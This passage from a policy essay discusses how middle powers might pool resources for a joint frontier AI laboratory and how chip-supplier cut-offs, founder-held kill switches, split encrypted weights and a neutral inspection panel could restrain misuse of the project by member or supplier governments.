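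Other advocates of cooperation between middle powers stress joint bargaining. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant power end up competing to be the most accommodating. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". In 2025 a group including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle powers should pool their talent, money and computing because none of them could reach the frontier alone. Pooling makes them a bigger customer and stops a supplier from playing them off against each other, but it doesn't give them the ability to make their own chips.

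Threatening to retaliate is probably most useful against small demands. Washington might drop a minor licence condition to avoid a quarrel with several allies at once, especially if American chip companies complained. It would not give up a policy it considered vital to its security just because the Dutch government might delay a few machines.

### Supplier power as a brake

Supplier power may threaten the project, but it could also protect the rest of the world from it. A joint laboratory might build dangerous systems in breach of its charter, or the host government might seize the machines and use the models against the other members. An outsider able to cut off supply could restrain the laboratory or the host, and the risk of a cutoff might deter members from misusing the project. MacAskill's plan uses the same kind of power against non-members. Countries that insist on training their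 own frontier models would be "cut out of any AI-related trade".

Withholding new chips is better suited to steady political pressure than to stopping a dangerous training run, because a cluster seized by a government would keep running on the chips it already had. A cloud company could stop the run quickly, but only if it controlled the building, and the government that seized the cluster would probably have soldiers there.

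Cutting off chips also fails as a check if the supplier state itself is misusing the project. The United States could hardly be relied on to cut off chips to an American site that its own government had taken over. MacAskill tries to solve this by giving leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches at the data centres, and by splitting the encrypted model weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The draft treaty mentions neither safeguard.

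The plan also doesn't specify how many founders would have to agree to use a kill switch. If one is enough, any founder could stop a project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. If all nine have to agree, the United States could veto a shutdown of its own sites. Requiring five of the nine would avoid both problems, but four governments with good evidence of a breach couldn't use the switch on their own. Someone would also have to make sure that the switch worked and that a government in possession of the building couldn't disconnect it.

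A supplier state's use of its power would have fewer checks. The US government would decide for itself whether the project had broken its charter, and would probably act when American interests were at stake, whether or not the charter was. Its treatment of the International Criminal Court, which had no neutral body to appeal to, is a reason for concern.

The members could accept supply cut-offs as an outside check on the project but limit who can trigger them. The charter could, for example, set up a panel of inspectors and judges, with no majority from any one country. If the panel found a serious breach, supplier states would have to suspend deliveries for 90 days, after which the panel would have to renew the suspension or let it lapse. Supplier states would promise to keep supplying unless the panel made such a finding. Belfield's chip agreement divides the work in a similar way, with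 an agency certifying countries and suppliers acting on the result. The panel would help the other members tell a justified cut-off from an ordinary attempt by Washington to get its way, so they would know when to object, though Washington would still be physically able to act alone.
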